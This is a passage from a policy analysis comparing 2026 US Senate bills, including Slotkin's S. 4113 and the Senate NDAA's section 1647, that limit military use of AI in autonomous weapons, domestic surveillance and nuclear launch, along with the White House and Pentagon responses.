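Gillibrand and Slotkin disagree most about weapons. Slotkin's limit applies when an autonomous weapon uses lethal force. Gillibrand's would stop the department from developing or buying such weapons, apart from a few types. She would allow semi-autonomous weapons, which attack only targets that an operator has selected, and supervised systems that defend bases, ships and other crewed platforms against incoming attacks. She would also allow some non-lethal systems and the interception of surface-to-air missiles.

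Most of these exceptions come from Directive 3000.09, which lets weapons of these types skip review by senior officials and allows other autonomous weapons if they pass that review. Gillibrand's bill would instead use the list to define what is legal. Slotkin's bill would probably allow the hour-long mission against armored vehicles, but it would probably be illegal under Gillibrand's unless Congress approved the weapon.

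Her bill also covers the targeting software that Slotkin's leaves out. Before the department used AI to recommend targets for lethal operations, an under secretary or the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff would have to certify in writing that it had met requirements on testing, legal review and record-keeping. Companies that supply the most important AI models would have to report stolen model weights (the files that make up a trained model) within 72 hours and dangerous model behavior within seven days.

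Schiff's bill would allow autonomous weapons but give a "designated commander" "ultimate discretion, judgment, and control" over each attack or type of attack. It defines the commander as the highest-ranking officer in the chain of command with authority over the weapon. That could be a general far from the fighting who is responsible for hundreds of attacks at once and might have little control over each one in practice. Most of these weapons would also need approval from three senior officials before development and again before use.

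Unlike Slotkin's bill, his specifies what a drone may do after it loses contact with its operator. The drone could attack only targets that an authorized operator had already selected. It is unclear whether an operator could satisfy this rule by selecting a class of targets before launch, such as all enemy tanks in an area.

Coons and Reed put more emphasis on using AI quickly. Their bill's official title refers to "maximizing autonomy and artificial intelligence systems". In a one-page summary, *Responsible Artificial Intelligence in Defense Act of 2026*, Coons and Reed (2026) warned that China and Russia were moving fast, and argued that "speed must be matched with care" because autonomous weapons were new territory. The bill would require testing of autonomous weapons that use AI, create a working group on autonomy, and require the secretary to report to Congress every year.

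Before the bill was introduced, Axios obtained a memo about it that described human oversight and manual override as necessary "until AI systems achieve a reliability threshold" (*Dems introduce bill for "responsible" defense AI*, 2026). By that description, some of the human control would be temporary. Slotkin's waiver also depends on how well a system performs, but it applies to one system at a time and expires.

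Kelly's phrase, "ultimate human responsibility", is more about who answers for an attack than about when a person has to make a decision. A commander could accept responsibility for a mission in advance and let the weapon choose its targets. In Small Wars Journal, Jovana Davidovic, who studies military ethics at the University of Iowa, raised a problem with any rule of this kind. The more autonomous a system is, she said, the more its developers' decisions determine what happens. Naming a commander would then make someone responsible who had less influence over the result than the engineers.

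### Ways around the limits

Slotkin's bill would let the secretary make exceptions, but Gillibrand's would require Congress to approve them. A secretary who wanted a forbidden type of weapon would have to send Congress a request explaining why semi-autonomous weapons or existing systems under human control could not do the job. The department could use the weapon only after Congress passed a joint resolution naming the weapon and its mission, and the approval would expire after three years.

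The procedure would be fairly quick. If the Armed Services Committee in either chamber did not act within 20 days, the resolution would advance without it. The Senate could not amend the resolution and could debate it for no more than 10 hours, so supporters would need a simple majority rather than the 60 votes for cloture. The military would still have less freedom to respond to a sudden threat, since even a fast vote in both chambers could take weeks.

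Gillibrand's 15-day notice rule is more flexible. In "extraordinary circumstances", the secretary could give notice up to 48 hours after the first use.

Schiff's bill has no waiver, but it is inconsistent about weapons already in service. About a year after enactment, the secretary would have to stop using any system he could not certify as compliant. Yet under the same section, he would also submit any justification he has for "continued use" while the department fixes the problem. Another section calls for reports every six months on noncompliant weapons still in the field, and a secretary could treat that provision as permission to keep using them.

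### Why Democrats filed separate bills

None of the other sponsors seems to have explained publicly why they wrote a new bill instead of joining Slotkin's. Reporters mostly described what the bills had in common. Axios traced Slotkin's, Gillibrand's and the Coons-Reed bill to the Pentagon's fight with Anthropic, and called the first two "similar". Senator Chris Coons's office also connected the Coons-Reed bill to the Pentagon's attempts to "blacklist" AI companies over their safeguards, in *Ranking Members Coons, Reed introduce bill to require human safeguards* (2026). Liang saw the Senate bills as a reaction to the administration's broader changes to military AI policy.

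These accounts explain why so many Democrats acted, but not why they acted separately. They probably did so partly because they wanted different laws. Gillibrand wanted to ban most autonomous weapons, and she could not have done that by cosponsoring a bill that allows them. In *Gillibrand Introduces Groundbreaking New Bill* (Office of Senator Kirsten Gillibrand, 2026), she called for "clear rules of the road that keep humans in charge". Slotkin's short bill would leave far more to the department.

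Timing and committee roles probably mattered too. The Senate committee finished its markup on 10 June, so a senator who introduced a bill the week before had a finished text to put forward and got public credit for it. Reed had more influence over the result than the others because, as the committee's senior Democrat, he negotiates with the chair. Schiff is not on the committee and could not offer amendments there, so introducing his own bill was one of the few ways he could press his ideas.

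Democrats do not seem to have quarreled publicly over the separate bills, whose sponsors agreed that the department should not set all of its own limits. Kelly voted against the committee's NDAA even though it included his AI provision on human responsibility. Small Wars Journal reported that he objected to the bill's $1.15 trillion cost and to the administration's conduct over the war with Iran. "We cannot write them another blank check," he said.

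## How did the Pentagon and the White House respond?

Neither the Pentagon nor the White House seems to have taken a public position on S. 4113. The statements that journalists cited alongside the bill arose from the Anthropic dispute or concerned military AI in general. The closest thing to a formal response came in July, when the White House objected to one section of the House defense bill that addresses some of the same issues.

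No official seems to have attacked the bill in public, even though Slotkin was on bad terms with the administration. The Independent reported that she had angered officials by appearing in a video that encouraged service members to refuse "illegal orders". The lack of a response is not a sign of approval, because administrations seldom comment on a minority-party senator's bill before a committee takes it up.

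### The claim that the limits already exist

The Pentagon's chief spokesman, Sean Parnell, stated its main position on X on Thursday 26 February, 19 days before Slotkin introduced the bill. He was answering Anthropic, and wrote that the department had "no interest" in using AI for mass surveillance of Americans, "which is illegal", or in developing autonomous weapons "that operate without human involvement". AP's *US military would only use Anthropic’s AI technology in legal ways* reported that he also repeated the demand to use Claude "for all lawful purposes", without detailing them. The Independent quoted his statement in its March article to show that the Pentagon thought it already complied with the limits Slotkin wanted, so it reads there like a reply to her.

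Parnell's assurance covers less than the bill does. He ruled out mass surveillance of Americans, while the bill would also restrict using AI to track a single person and would protect foreigners in the United States. He called mass surveillance illegal, but Amodei had complained that agencies can legally buy and combine records on millions of people. If Pentagon lawyers do not count that as surveillance, Parnell's statement does not rule it out. "Human involvement" is also a lower standard than "appropriate levels of human judgment and supervision", because a commander who orders a drone to take off is involved in whatever it does next. Parnell also did not mention nuclear weapons.

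Parnell's statement implies that a law might seem unnecessary if the department has no wish to do these things, though officials do not appear to have made that argument against S. 4113 directly. There is a reasonable case for it, because Congress amends laws slowly and a badly worded limit could keep a useful weapon out of service for years. Senator Mike Rounds, the South Dakota Republican, made a related point in NOTUS's *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate*, saying that anyone who writes an AI policy will find that "six months later it's outdated". He was talking about policy in general, but the problem would be worse for a statute.

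The counterargument is that "no interest" describes the intentions of the department's current leaders, which they or their successors could change. If Parnell's assurance is accurate, a law would also constrain the department little, because it would forbid only what officials had already ruled out. Michael Horowitz, who worked on the 2023 version of Directive 3000.09 as a Pentagon official under President Biden, told NOTUS that he was not very worried about a new version because he trusted the military to want reliable weapons. But he also thought that Congress "could make a difference" by passing a law that kept people at the center of decisions to use force.

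Pentagon officials have sometimes described their policy as stricter than it is. In June, a Defense Department official told NOTUS that under the directive "a human operator has always been in the loop when using autonomous capabilities". The directive does not require this. *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, corrected a colonel who made the same mistake about the original directive in 2021. Horowitz told reporters in January 2023 that the revised version "does not prohibit the development of any particular weapon system", according to Breaking Defense (2023). The official quoted by NOTUS may have meant that operators had always been in the loop in practice, but past practice would not bind the department on future weapons.

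Staffing is another weakness of relying on policy. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, reviewed the Pentagon office that has overseen the responsible use of AI since 2022. As of February 2026, the month of Parnell's post, the office had filled only three of its 10 authorized positions, according to Oliverio (2026), in *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department’s ambitions*. A statute would not fill the seven vacant positions, and S. 4113 provides no money for oversight staff.

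### Emil Michael and the nominees

Emil Michael, the department's technology chief, does not seem to have commented on the bill. He represented the Pentagon in the talks with Anthropic, and Responsible Statecraft describes him as a staunch advocate of military AI. Roberto González, who criticized both Senate bills, named Michael as an example of an under secretary who could approve high-consequence uses under Gillibrand's proposal. None of this establishes what Michael thinks of a statute, since an official can refuse to let a supplier set limits and still accept them from Congress.

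The views of the nominees whom Senator Elissa Slotkin questioned about AI are also unclear. Her office said in March that she had pressed Trump administration nominees on the subject at a recent hearing, but its press release did not name them or report their answers. This may have been the 26 February hearing, which she attended, according to the Senate Armed Services Committee's transcript (2026). The nominees that day were Mark Ditlevson, for a post in homeland defense, and Brian Birdwell, for one in sustainment (maintenance and supply). Senators asked them how they would defend the country while preserving civil liberties, according to IANS's *From Arctic to border, US senators test Pentagon nominees* (2026). Ditlevson's answer would matter more for the surveillance limit, because his post deals with military activity inside the United States.

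### Hegseth, Vance and the commanders

Senior figures have spoken about military AI in quite different tones, though none of the following remarks was about S. 4113. Hegseth said at a SpaceX event in January that the department would judge AI models on whether they were accurate, relevant to the mission and "without ideological constraints that limit lawful military applications". He promised that the department's AI would "not be woke", NOTUS reported. He was objecting to limits that companies build into their products or write into their contracts. Taken literally, his standard is compatible with Slotkin's bill, because a use that Congress had banned would no longer be lawful.

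Vice President JD Vance sounded closer to Slotkin, who has said that the human should remain the decision maker. In a commencement address at the Air Force Academy in late May, he said AI was changing the battlefield "in some ways positively, in some ways not", and urged the graduates to "be jealous and selfish about your role as the decision maker in warfare". This was advice, and Vance did not propose a rule. Officers can follow it only if the weapon and the plan of attack leave them a decision to make. If the department buys a drone that picks its own targets after launch, the officer decides only whether and where to launch it.

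Admiral Frank Bradley, the head of Special Operations Command, was more concerned with reliability. He said American troops "have to be very careful" about using AI, and that people needed to be confident it would "deliver violence only where we intend it to be delivered". This standard resembles the commander's-intent test in Slotkin's waiver. A fully autonomous weapon that had performed well enough in tests could in principle meet it without a person approving each target.

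Admiral Brad Cooper, the commander of American forces in the Middle East, made the firmest promise. "Humans will always make final decisions on what to shoot" and when to shoot, he said during the Iran war, about a week before Slotkin introduced her bill, according to The Independent. Read literally, his promise goes further than her bill. The hour-long mission against armored vehicles would break it, because the machine picks the individual vehicles, but the mission could be legal under S. 4113.

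Cooper also said AI tools could do in seconds work that had taken hours or days. The value of a human's final decision depends on how much of the saved time that person can spend checking the target. Neither Cooper's promise nor Slotkin's bill sets a minimum time for this check.

### The memorandum of 5 June

President Trump signed a national security memorandum on AI on 5 June 2026, the same day that the House Armed Services Committee approved its defense bill. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) covers the Pentagon, the intelligence agencies and other agencies with a national security role, so it applies to more of the government than S. 4113. It cites existing laws but does not mention Slotkin's bill or any other bill then pending in Congress.

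The memorandum's main purpose is to speed up the adoption of AI. Trump wrote that earlier administrations had imposed "undue bureaucracy", and he told agencies to remove unnecessary barriers and make the most advanced models widely available to their staff. Three days earlier, he had signed an executive order on AI that rejected "overly burdensome regulation", as Responsible Statecraft reported. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Signs Historic Directive on AI* (2026), a fact sheet on the memorandum, also stressed responsible use and clear accountability.

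The memorandum bars agencies from developing or using AI for "unauthorized or unlawful surveillance activities", which adds little to existing law. An agency that may legally buy location records and search them without AI can still search them with AI. Slotkin's bill would add to existing law by requiring an individualized legal basis for every use of AI to monitor people in the United States. The memorandum also refers to protecting the privacy of "American citizens", a narrower group than the one in her bill.

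The published text does not mention nuclear weapons. Trump called for a classified annex on sensitive matters within 90 days. The annex might cover nuclear weapons, but the public would have no way of knowing.

Trump also rescinded National Security Memorandum 25, which President Biden had signed in October 2024, along with its "associated guidance". That guidance included a framework that prohibited agencies from using AI to track people solely because they exercised their constitutional rights, and from removing a human from actions "critical to informing and executing" a president's decision to use nuclear weapons, a phrase that reappears in Schiff's bill. So the executive branch had already adopted limits similar to parts of two of the three that Slotkin proposed, and they lasted less than 20 months. This is the best evidence for the argument that policy is a weak substitute for law.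 Trump did order a new policy, due within 90 days, on the governance of AI in national security systems, and its drafters could have restored some of these limits.

Some of the memorandum's general requirements could support human control. Agencies must ensure that their AI is "controllable", which the memorandum defines as the ability to monitor a system's operation and results and "take corrective action as needed". On a strict reading, a drone without a radio link might fail this test, since nobody can correct it in flight, but the words "as needed" allow a looser reading. Commanders and agency heads remain accountable for meeting legal obligations on civil liberties, but the memorandum creates no rights enforceable in court. The Pentagon and the intelligence agencies had 120 days, until early October, to submit standard methods for testing AI. These might help settle how many trials a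 fair comparison between machines and people requires, which S. 4113 leaves open.

The memorandum's strictest language concerns suppliers. No company may have the ability to disable an AI system that the military depends on or to prevent its use. Agencies must end contracts with companies that repeatedly act against the memorandum's policies, as far as the law permits. *National Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI and Streamline Procurement* (2026), a client note from the law firm Crowell & Moring, took this to mean companies that want to limit how the government uses their products. Agency heads can make exceptions for up to a year and must report them to two White House advisers within 30 days. Under Slotkin's bill, waivers would suspend a limit on the government rather than on its suppliers, and the secretary would have to report them to Congress.

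Critics mostly saw the memorandum as loosening the rules. The Electronic Privacy Information Center, a civil liberties group, wrote in *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026) that the memorandum "pays lip service" to constitutional rights and privacy laws. Crowell & Moring thought it could lead to a major change in policy on autonomous warfare, though that would depend on what the Pentagon did with the directive.

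### The order to rewrite Directive 3000.09

Trump gave Hegseth 90 days, until 3 September, to update Directive 3000.09 and told him to review it every year after that. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* noted that the directive had never had a fixed schedule for revision.

The order includes few instructions about the new directive's content. The directive is supposed to keep up with AI's capabilities, respect the chain of command and agree with the memorandum's other policies. Trump did not tell the department whether to keep, tighten or drop the standard of "appropriate levels of human judgment", and the phrase "human judgment" does not appear in the memorandum. A yearly review could help the department correct outdated rules, which had worried Rounds, but it would also give officials a regular opportunity to weaken the rules.

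Outside experts disagreed about how much to change the directive's definitions. *Defining Autonomy* argued for treating the whole "kill chain", the sequence of steps from finding a target to striking it, as a weapon system, and for updating the definition of a lethal autonomous weapon to match. The directive might then cover targeting software such as Maven, which Slotkin's weapons limit leaves out. Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, published on 24 July, favored a more modest update of the existing terms. The definitions determine which weapons need approval from senior officials before development and fielding.

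Some Democrats suspected that the administration wanted to weaken the directive. Senator Ruben Gallego of Arizona wrote to Hegseth in June to ask what the department was considering, and had not received an answer when he spoke to NOTUS. He feared that the Pentagon would move too fast. He said that when people are taken out of decisions to kill, killing becomes easier and "it's easier for you to go to war".

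As of early December 2026, three months after the deadline, the department does not seem to have published a new directive. It may have missed the deadline or finished a version and kept it internal, although it released the 2023 update to the public. The 2023 text is still the latest public version, so nobody outside the government can say whether the standard of human judgment will remain.

The department has meanwhile pressed ahead with autonomous weapons. On 30 September Hegseth announced plans for an Autonomous Warfare Command to bring the military's scattered drone programs under one four-star headquarters. A 30 November memo set a target of 1 October 2027 for the command to begin operating, according to *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026). The Pentagon plans to send Trump its choice of commander by 7 January. The memo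 gives the command the mission of building and sustaining cheap unmanned systems on a large scale. Vincent's account of the memo does not mention a revised Directive 3000.09.

The new command needs authorization from Congress, and the memo calls for talks with Congress about the command's powers by 31 December. But the two officials in charge of the project, who wrote the memo, added that if legislation did not come, the secretary "can delegate available authorities as necessary". Although the remark was about organization and purchasing rather than limits on AI, it shows a willingness to go as far as existing law allows without waiting for Congress.

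### Formal positions on the defense bills

The White House states its official view of a bill in a Statement of Administration Policy, usually shortly before a floor vote. On 21 July, the Office of Management and Budget's *Statement of Administration Policy* (2026) on the House defense bill, H.R. 8800, opposed section 1524, which would set requirements for the Pentagon's update of its policy on autonomous weapons. This is the administration's only known formal objection to a limit on military AI in the debate over the fiscal 2027 bills.

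The budget office objected on practical grounds. It called the section's language imprecise and said that "metrics for qualitative requirements", such as the degree of "human involvement", were difficult to define and measure. It made a similar complaint about the section's rules for decision support systems, which include software that recommends targets. It said the section would force the department into an "overly bureaucratic approach" that would discourage innovation and delay new capabilities that could save American lives.

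The complaint about metrics has some merit. Counting a Maven user's clicks, for example, would indicate plenty of human involvement even if the user never looked closely at the target. The department could measure involvement better by recording how long operators had to examine each recommendation and how often they rejected one.

The objection also weakens Parnell's assurance. In February he promised that the department did not want weapons without "human involvement", and in July the White House called the degree of human involvement hard to define. Both statements can be true, since people can recognize a complete absence of involvement without being able to measure degrees of it. But if the administration cannot define how much involvement is enough, Congress can check whether the department is keeping its promise only in the most extreme cases.

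Only part of the objection to section 1524 would apply to S. 4113. Slotkin's weapons limit is imprecise, but its key phrase comes from the Pentagon's own directive, so the administration would be criticizing wording it already uses. The bill requires a numerical comparison only for a waiver, though the White House could also call the waiver's certifications and notices bureaucratic. The objection does not address nuclear launch or domestic surveillance.

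The White House objected less strongly to the AI section than to several others. It wrote that it "opposes" section 1524 but "strongly opposes" other sections, including a restriction on space-based missile interceptors and a ban on building certain warships abroad. It also raised a constitutional objection to a section on the military's regional commands, but not to the one on AI. The statement contains no veto threat. Defense Daily's *White House Details ‘Concerns’ With Shipbuilding, Spaced-Based Interceptor Oversight In House’s NDAA* led with ships and missile defense.

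The House section that the administration opposed was fairly mild. Liang described the House committee's approach to autonomous weapons as less specific than the Senate's and more deferential to the Pentagon. Since the administration found the House version too bureaucratic, it would probably object more strongly to the Senate's detailed rules on testing, supervision and record-keeping.

The White House does not seem to have issued a Statement of Administration Policy on the Senate bill, S. 4784, by early December. These statements usually accompany floor action, so the absence of one does not mean that the White House accepts the bill's AI sections. In July, the White House budget office wrote that it expected to work with Congress to resolve its concerns before the final bill reached the president. It could therefore seek changes to the AI sections while House and Senate negotiators wrote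 the compromise text, without threatening a veto.

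## Which of the bill's limits entered the Senate defense bill?

The Senate's defense bill limits AI in the same three areas as Slotkin's bill, S. 4113, but it rewrites every limit. It leaves the surveillance limit with almost no force and adds a long list of duties to the weapons limit. Slotkin was therefore partly right when she told NOTUS on 2 June 2026 that she expected her bill to be in the base text of the NDAA, which she took as a sign of bipartisan agreement.

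The text of the Senate defense bill, reproduced in Bill Sponsor's *Senate Bill 4784* (2026), puts all three limits in section 1647. That section would become part of title 10 of the U.S. Code, the permanent law on the armed forces. A shorter section, 1653, covers human responsibility for the use of force. The Senate Armed Services Committee finished its markup on 10 June and approved the bill by 18 votes to 9. The committee's chair, Roger Wicker, filed it on 15 June as S. 4784, with committee report S. Rept. 119-127.

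| | S. 4113 (Slotkin's bill) | S. 4784 (Senate defense bill) |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear launch | No AI in carrying out a launch or detonation | No AI for the decision to start a launch or detonation (sec. 1647) |
| Domestic surveillance | Requires an "individualized, articulable legal basis"; no AI used solely to monitor protected activities | No AI monitoring that the Constitution forbids; exempts activities that follow applicable law (sec. 1647) |
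| Lethal force | Autonomous weapons require appropriate human judgment and supervision | Autonomous weapons require appropriate human judgment, with separate duties on supervision, testing and records (secs. 1647 and 1653) |
| Waivers | Secretary may waive the weapons limit for up to a year at a time | No waiver, but a list of exempt systems and a clause protecting rapid deployment in a crisis or war (sec. 1647) |
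| Reports to Congress | Notice within five days of each waiver, and after substantial changes to the system | Yearly report until 2037 (sec. 1647) and a report on human responsibility (sec. 1653); no notices about individual weapons |

### Nuclear launch

The committee's bill would ban using AI "for the decision to initiate the launch or detonation of a nuclear weapon". Like the Coons-Reed bill and unlike Slotkin's, it covers only the decision, so the department could automate every step after the president gives the order.

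Slotkin's office, by contrast, said in *Slotkin Statement on Voting No in the Armed Services Committee* (Office of Senator Elissa Slotkin, 2026) that the defense bill would ensure "that a human is on the switch to launch nuclear weapons". S. 4113 would do that, but S. 4784 would not. The Senate text is closer to what her office promised in March, when it said the president alone should decide whether to launch.

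The ban is less clear about AI that only advises the president. The phrase "for the decision" could cover software that assesses a warning or recommends a response. But the section also applies to "autonomy", which it defines to include simple automatic functions, so this broad reading might outlaw ordinary warning equipment. Pentagon lawyers would almost certainly choose the narrower reading, which lets a machine advise the president but not make the decision. The committee did not adopt Gillibrand's ban on AI in nuclear targeting, as Liang pointed out.

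### Domestic surveillance

The surveillance limit begins much like Slotkin's. It covers the "monitoring, tracking, profiling, or targeting" of people in the United States, wherever the data comes from, and adds the collection, querying and analysis of information about them. It protects anyone "reasonably believed" to be in the country, so it would cover a foreign student as well as a citizen.

The Senate bill's surveillance ban applies to activity "not otherwise permissible under the Constitution" and exempts "activities conducted in accordance with applicable provisions of law". It would therefore stop the department from using AI only for surveillance that was already illegal. The Senate bill also drops Slotkin's requirement of an individualized basis and her ban on using AI solely to monitor protests and other protected activities.

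S. 4113 would stop the department from using AI to analyze purchased phone data on everyone in Detroit. S. 4784 would allow this if buying and searching the data were lawful. In *Carpenter v. United States* (2018), the Supreme Court held that the government generally needs a warrant to demand a person's location history from a phone company, but it did not decide whether agencies may buy similar data. If the courts ruled against such purchases, S. 4784's ban would apply to them, but the Constitution would already forbid them.

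The limit would therefore do little to address Amodei's complaint in February that the law allows too much. It would also do little to narrow an "any lawful use" contract, because the Senate text would permit almost the same surveillance as the contract. None of the bill's AI sections, 1641 to 1655, would stop the department from demanding such terms.

Another clause might further weaken the surveillance limit. It exempts all systems from Section 1647's "requirements" except lethal autonomous weapons and AI used in "lethal targeting engagements". Software that searches phone records is not a weapon and is usually not part of a lethal attack, so a literal reading of the clause would leave the surveillance ban with almost nothing to prohibit.

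A court would probably try to avoid that result, since judges prefer not to read one part of a law in a way that makes another part pointless. They could hold that the bans are "prohibitions", the word used in the section's heading, and that the exclusion removes only "requirements" such as testing. But a surveillance case might never reach a court, because people seldom find out that an agency is watching them, so in practice the Pentagon's lawyers would settle the question. Negotiators could avoid the problem by adding a sentence that applies the bans to all AI systems.

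Liang found the committee's text "less specific in its protections against domestic surveillance" than the other Democratic proposals. That description is mild, because the Senate text contains no test of its own. Steptoe's summary of the Coons-Reed bill mentions a warrant requirement. If the summary is right, the committee dropped that requirement when it adapted the bill.

### Lethal force

The weapons limit is the closest to Slotkin's. It would bar the department from using lethal force with autonomous weapons "without incorporation of appropriate levels of human judgment". The committee left out her words "and supervision", but another part of the section would require personnel to "consistently monitor" any AI-enabled autonomous weapon in use.

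The committee also tried to define "appropriate levels of human judgment", the phrase that critics had called a loophole in S. 4113. It created two levels based on risk. A weapon is at Level 1 if a failure would pose little or no risk to human life or safety, and at Level 2 if the risk would be moderate or high. Neither level specifies how much judgment a person must exercise. Nearly every lethal weapon would be at Level 2, which would require the full set of tests but would not require anyone to approve a target.

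A second standard, from Kelly, requires that weapons let commanders and operators exercise "ultimate human responsibility" over the use of force. The section defines this as the ability to understand how the weapon is being used, to supervise or stop it "when appropriate given system design", and to make sure it follows the law. Slotkin's office said the defense bill would give a human "ultimate decision authority" when deadly autonomous weapons are fired, which is a stronger requirement than responsibility for the attack.

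The definition of an autonomous weapon may have a gap. A weapon does not qualify solely because it uses "autonomous terminal guidance" to find and follow a "target class" that a person designated before or at launch. Terminal guidance normally means steering in the last part of a munition's flight. But the department could argue that a drone sent to attack any tank in an area is also following a target class that a person chose. If that argument succeeded, neither the ban nor the testing rules would apply to the drone.

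The drafters probably did not intend this. A separate exemption for terminal guidance applies only when a person has designated an individual target and the weapon does not have to choose among several. That exemption would be unnecessary if the definition already excluded weapons that choose within a class. Negotiators could resolve the conflict by using the narrower wording in both provisions.

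The Senate text goes further than S. 4113 in one respect. It covers AI that helps people validate a target, decide to attack it, locate it or set the conditions of the attack, so it would apply to much of what the Maven Smart System does. But because the list begins with validating a potential target, it might not cover software that only suggests new targets for analysts to consider.

### Exemptions in place of a waiver

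The committee dropped Slotkin's waiver, along with the certification and test results that Congress would have received each time.

The Senate text exempts ten categories of systems from the review, design and testing rules. They include supervised weapons that intercept sudden or massed attacks, supervised weapons that defend drones and uncrewed vessels, mines, unarmed platforms, and systems that are not weapons. Most of the list comes from Directive 3000.09. Schiff's bill has similar exemptions that could undo his surveillance rules. The Senate's exemptions avoid this problem because they do not apply to the three bans. A ship's missile defenses, for example, would be exempt from the extra reviews but would still require an appropriate level of human judgment.

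The last substantive clause may matter more in wartime, and the United States was at war with Iran when the committee approved it. Under it, nothing in section 1647 may be read as preventing the lawful use of military capabilities, or the "rapid development and deployment" of AI-based ones in a crisis, conflict or war. To rely on it, the secretary would not have to certify anything, notify Congress or stop after a year. The department could cite the clause to skip a slow test or review.

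The clause protects only "lawful" use of existing capabilities, and a use that violated one of the three bans would not be lawful. But the clause also protects rapid deployment, and it does not repeat the word "lawful" there. S. 4113's waiver is easier to oversee because each use would produce a document that Congress could read.

The same clause describes the whole section as "temporary in nature" until the technology needs less direct oversight. It sets no end date and no test for when that point has arrived, so the section would remain law until Congress repealed it. But the yearly reports to Congress would end in January 2037.

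### Duties that S. 4113 lacks

Section 1647's detailed rules would apply to all covered autonomous weapons and targeting systems outside the exempt categories, not only to weapons that need a waiver.

**Supervision, intervention and fail-safes.** Operators must be able to supervise a weapon during a mission and stop its use of force at any stage. The weapon needs fail-safes that let people take manual control if an enemy jams it or feeds it false signals. These duties apply only "to the maximum extent practicable" and when appropriate for the system's design. A designer could build a drone without a radio link and argue that intervention was not appropriate for it. But the drone might still violate an earlier part of the section, which requires, without either qualification, that operators keep a way to switch off a deployed system that behaves illegally or unexpectedly.

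**Records.** As far as practicable, weapons must record target selection, the logic of their decisions and what their operators did, in enough detail for a later review. S. 4113 has no equivalent requirement for weapons in general, so under that bill investigators of a mistaken attack might have much less evidence.

The under secretary for research and engineering, or another person the secretary chooses, would have to verify each weapon system before development and again before use, after consulting the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. Reviewers would check that the weapon finishes its attacks within the time and area its commander intended, and that it otherwise stops or requests further instructions. Each verification would last three years. Weapons that had passed the department's earlier reviews, or had been exempt from them, would also need verification.

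The 2023 directive requires approval from three senior officials, including the department's policy chief. The Senate text requires approval from only one, an under secretary. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's negotiator with Anthropic, held that post when the committee voted. A "substantially similar variant" of a verified weapon also needs no review of its own. This saves time when a manufacturer makes a minor change, but a small software update can greatly change how an AI weapon behaves.

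**Testing.** The department's director of operational test and evaluation must ensure that systems work in realistic conditions against enemies who adapt. Testers must look for unexpected behavior, confirm that engineers can quickly correct the algorithms, and check that later changes have not weakened safety features. The section omits the comparison with human operators that S. 4113 would require before a waiver, and it sets no maximum error rate.

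The testing office may not be able to do all this. It would have a new duty to test every covered weapon, while the Pentagon's budget request for the year would, according to Liang, cut its funding by two-thirds.

The Senate defense bill requires operators to regularly practice identifying and attacking targets manually, so that they can still fight when the AI fails. It also requires that they have a way to report doubts about a weapon "without fear of reprisal". S. 4113 contains neither requirement.

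The department would have to collect reports of failures, unintended behavior and near misses in a single incident repository, modeled on aviation safety reporting. An incident counts if a system picked a target its commander did not intend, even if nobody fired. Such near misses are likely to be much more common than wrongful deaths, and they can reveal a fault before it kills anyone. But the section does not require the department to give the reports to Congress or publish them.

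For the hour-long mission against armored vehicles, these rules would require an official to verify the weapon before its development and again before its first use. The weapon would have to stop when the hour ended or it reached the edge of its area, and record why it attacked each vehicle. If it chose a school bus and the operator stopped it in time, the unit would report a near miss. But no one would have to approve each vehicle before the weapon fired, so the mission would probably be as legal as under S. 4113.

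Section 1653 adds accountability rules. Within 180 days, the secretary would have to issue regulations that keep the use of force under an identifiable human chain of command. After any attack involving an AI-enabled weapon, reviewers would have to be able to identify the people responsible. Exercises would have to check for automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine's suggestion too readily, and test whether commanders can question or override the system.

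Section 1653 also requires weapons to comply with Directive 3000.09 "or any successor directive", whereas S. 4113 refers to the 2023 version. The department could therefore change that requirement by rewriting its own policy, as Trump had ordered it to do five days before the committee's vote. Section 1647 would preserve the phrase "appropriate levels of human judgment" regardless of the new directive's wording.

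In *Senate NDAA Draft Strengthens Human Oversight of Autonomous Weapons*, Rocco welcomed the text on behalf of Americans for Responsible Innovation and called the reviews, the privacy assessments and the incident repository important steps. A week before the vote, the group had asked the committees to require a human to approve each target, but the Senate text does not require this. The privacy assessments would apply to AI that uses protected personal or medical data and to AI whose failure would severely affect its mission, so much of the targeting software the section covers would probably need one.

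### Faster adoption of autonomous weapons

The limits are part of a bill that promotes autonomous weapons. Section 1647 opens by making it the department's policy to "maximize uses of autonomy and artificial intelligence capabilities" as far as practicable, with appropriate human oversight. S. 4113 also calls for aggressive adoption of AI, but only in a statement of opinion, while the Senate's version would be official policy under permanent law.

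Section 917 concerns a new Robotic and Autonomous Systems Command under a four-star officer. A committee staff member told Breaking Defense that the command would help the services "integrate and go fast" with uncrewed systems (*SASC’s $1.14T defense policy bill creates combatant command for drones*). Liang understood the bill as requiring the command, but according to the committee's summary, the bill permits one. The Pentagon's planned Autonomous Warfare Command needs this kind of authorization.

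Committee staff said the new command would also have "some test and evaluation authorities". PRIA's *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027*, an automated summary of the bill, describes the commander as the main operational tester of robotic and autonomous systems. If the summary is right, the organization responsible for getting drones to the troops quickly would also help judge whether they were ready. Section 1647 gives the Pentagon's independent testing director the final duty to ensure that covered weapons work, so the command's influence on that judgment would depend largely on how the two offices divided the testing.

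Several other provisions support wider military use of AI and autonomous systems. The committee added more than $1 billion for uncrewed vessels, according to its summary. Section 1653 would order the chairman of the Joint Chiefs to write a joint doctrine for autonomous warfare that covers drone swarms and "fully autonomous units". Section 1641 would create a department-wide system for deploying AI agents "at scale and speed". These agents are programs that carry out multi-step tasks with little supervision. The next section would require security standards for them by 15 December 2027, including rules on what they may do and which data they may access.

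All of this is consistent with Slotkin's position, since she has always presented her limits as compatible with rapid adoption, but it affects how much those limits would matter. If the department fields far more autonomous weapons, reviewers will have more systems to check even if the review process is well designed, and the three-year renewals will add to their work.

### Who deserves the credit?

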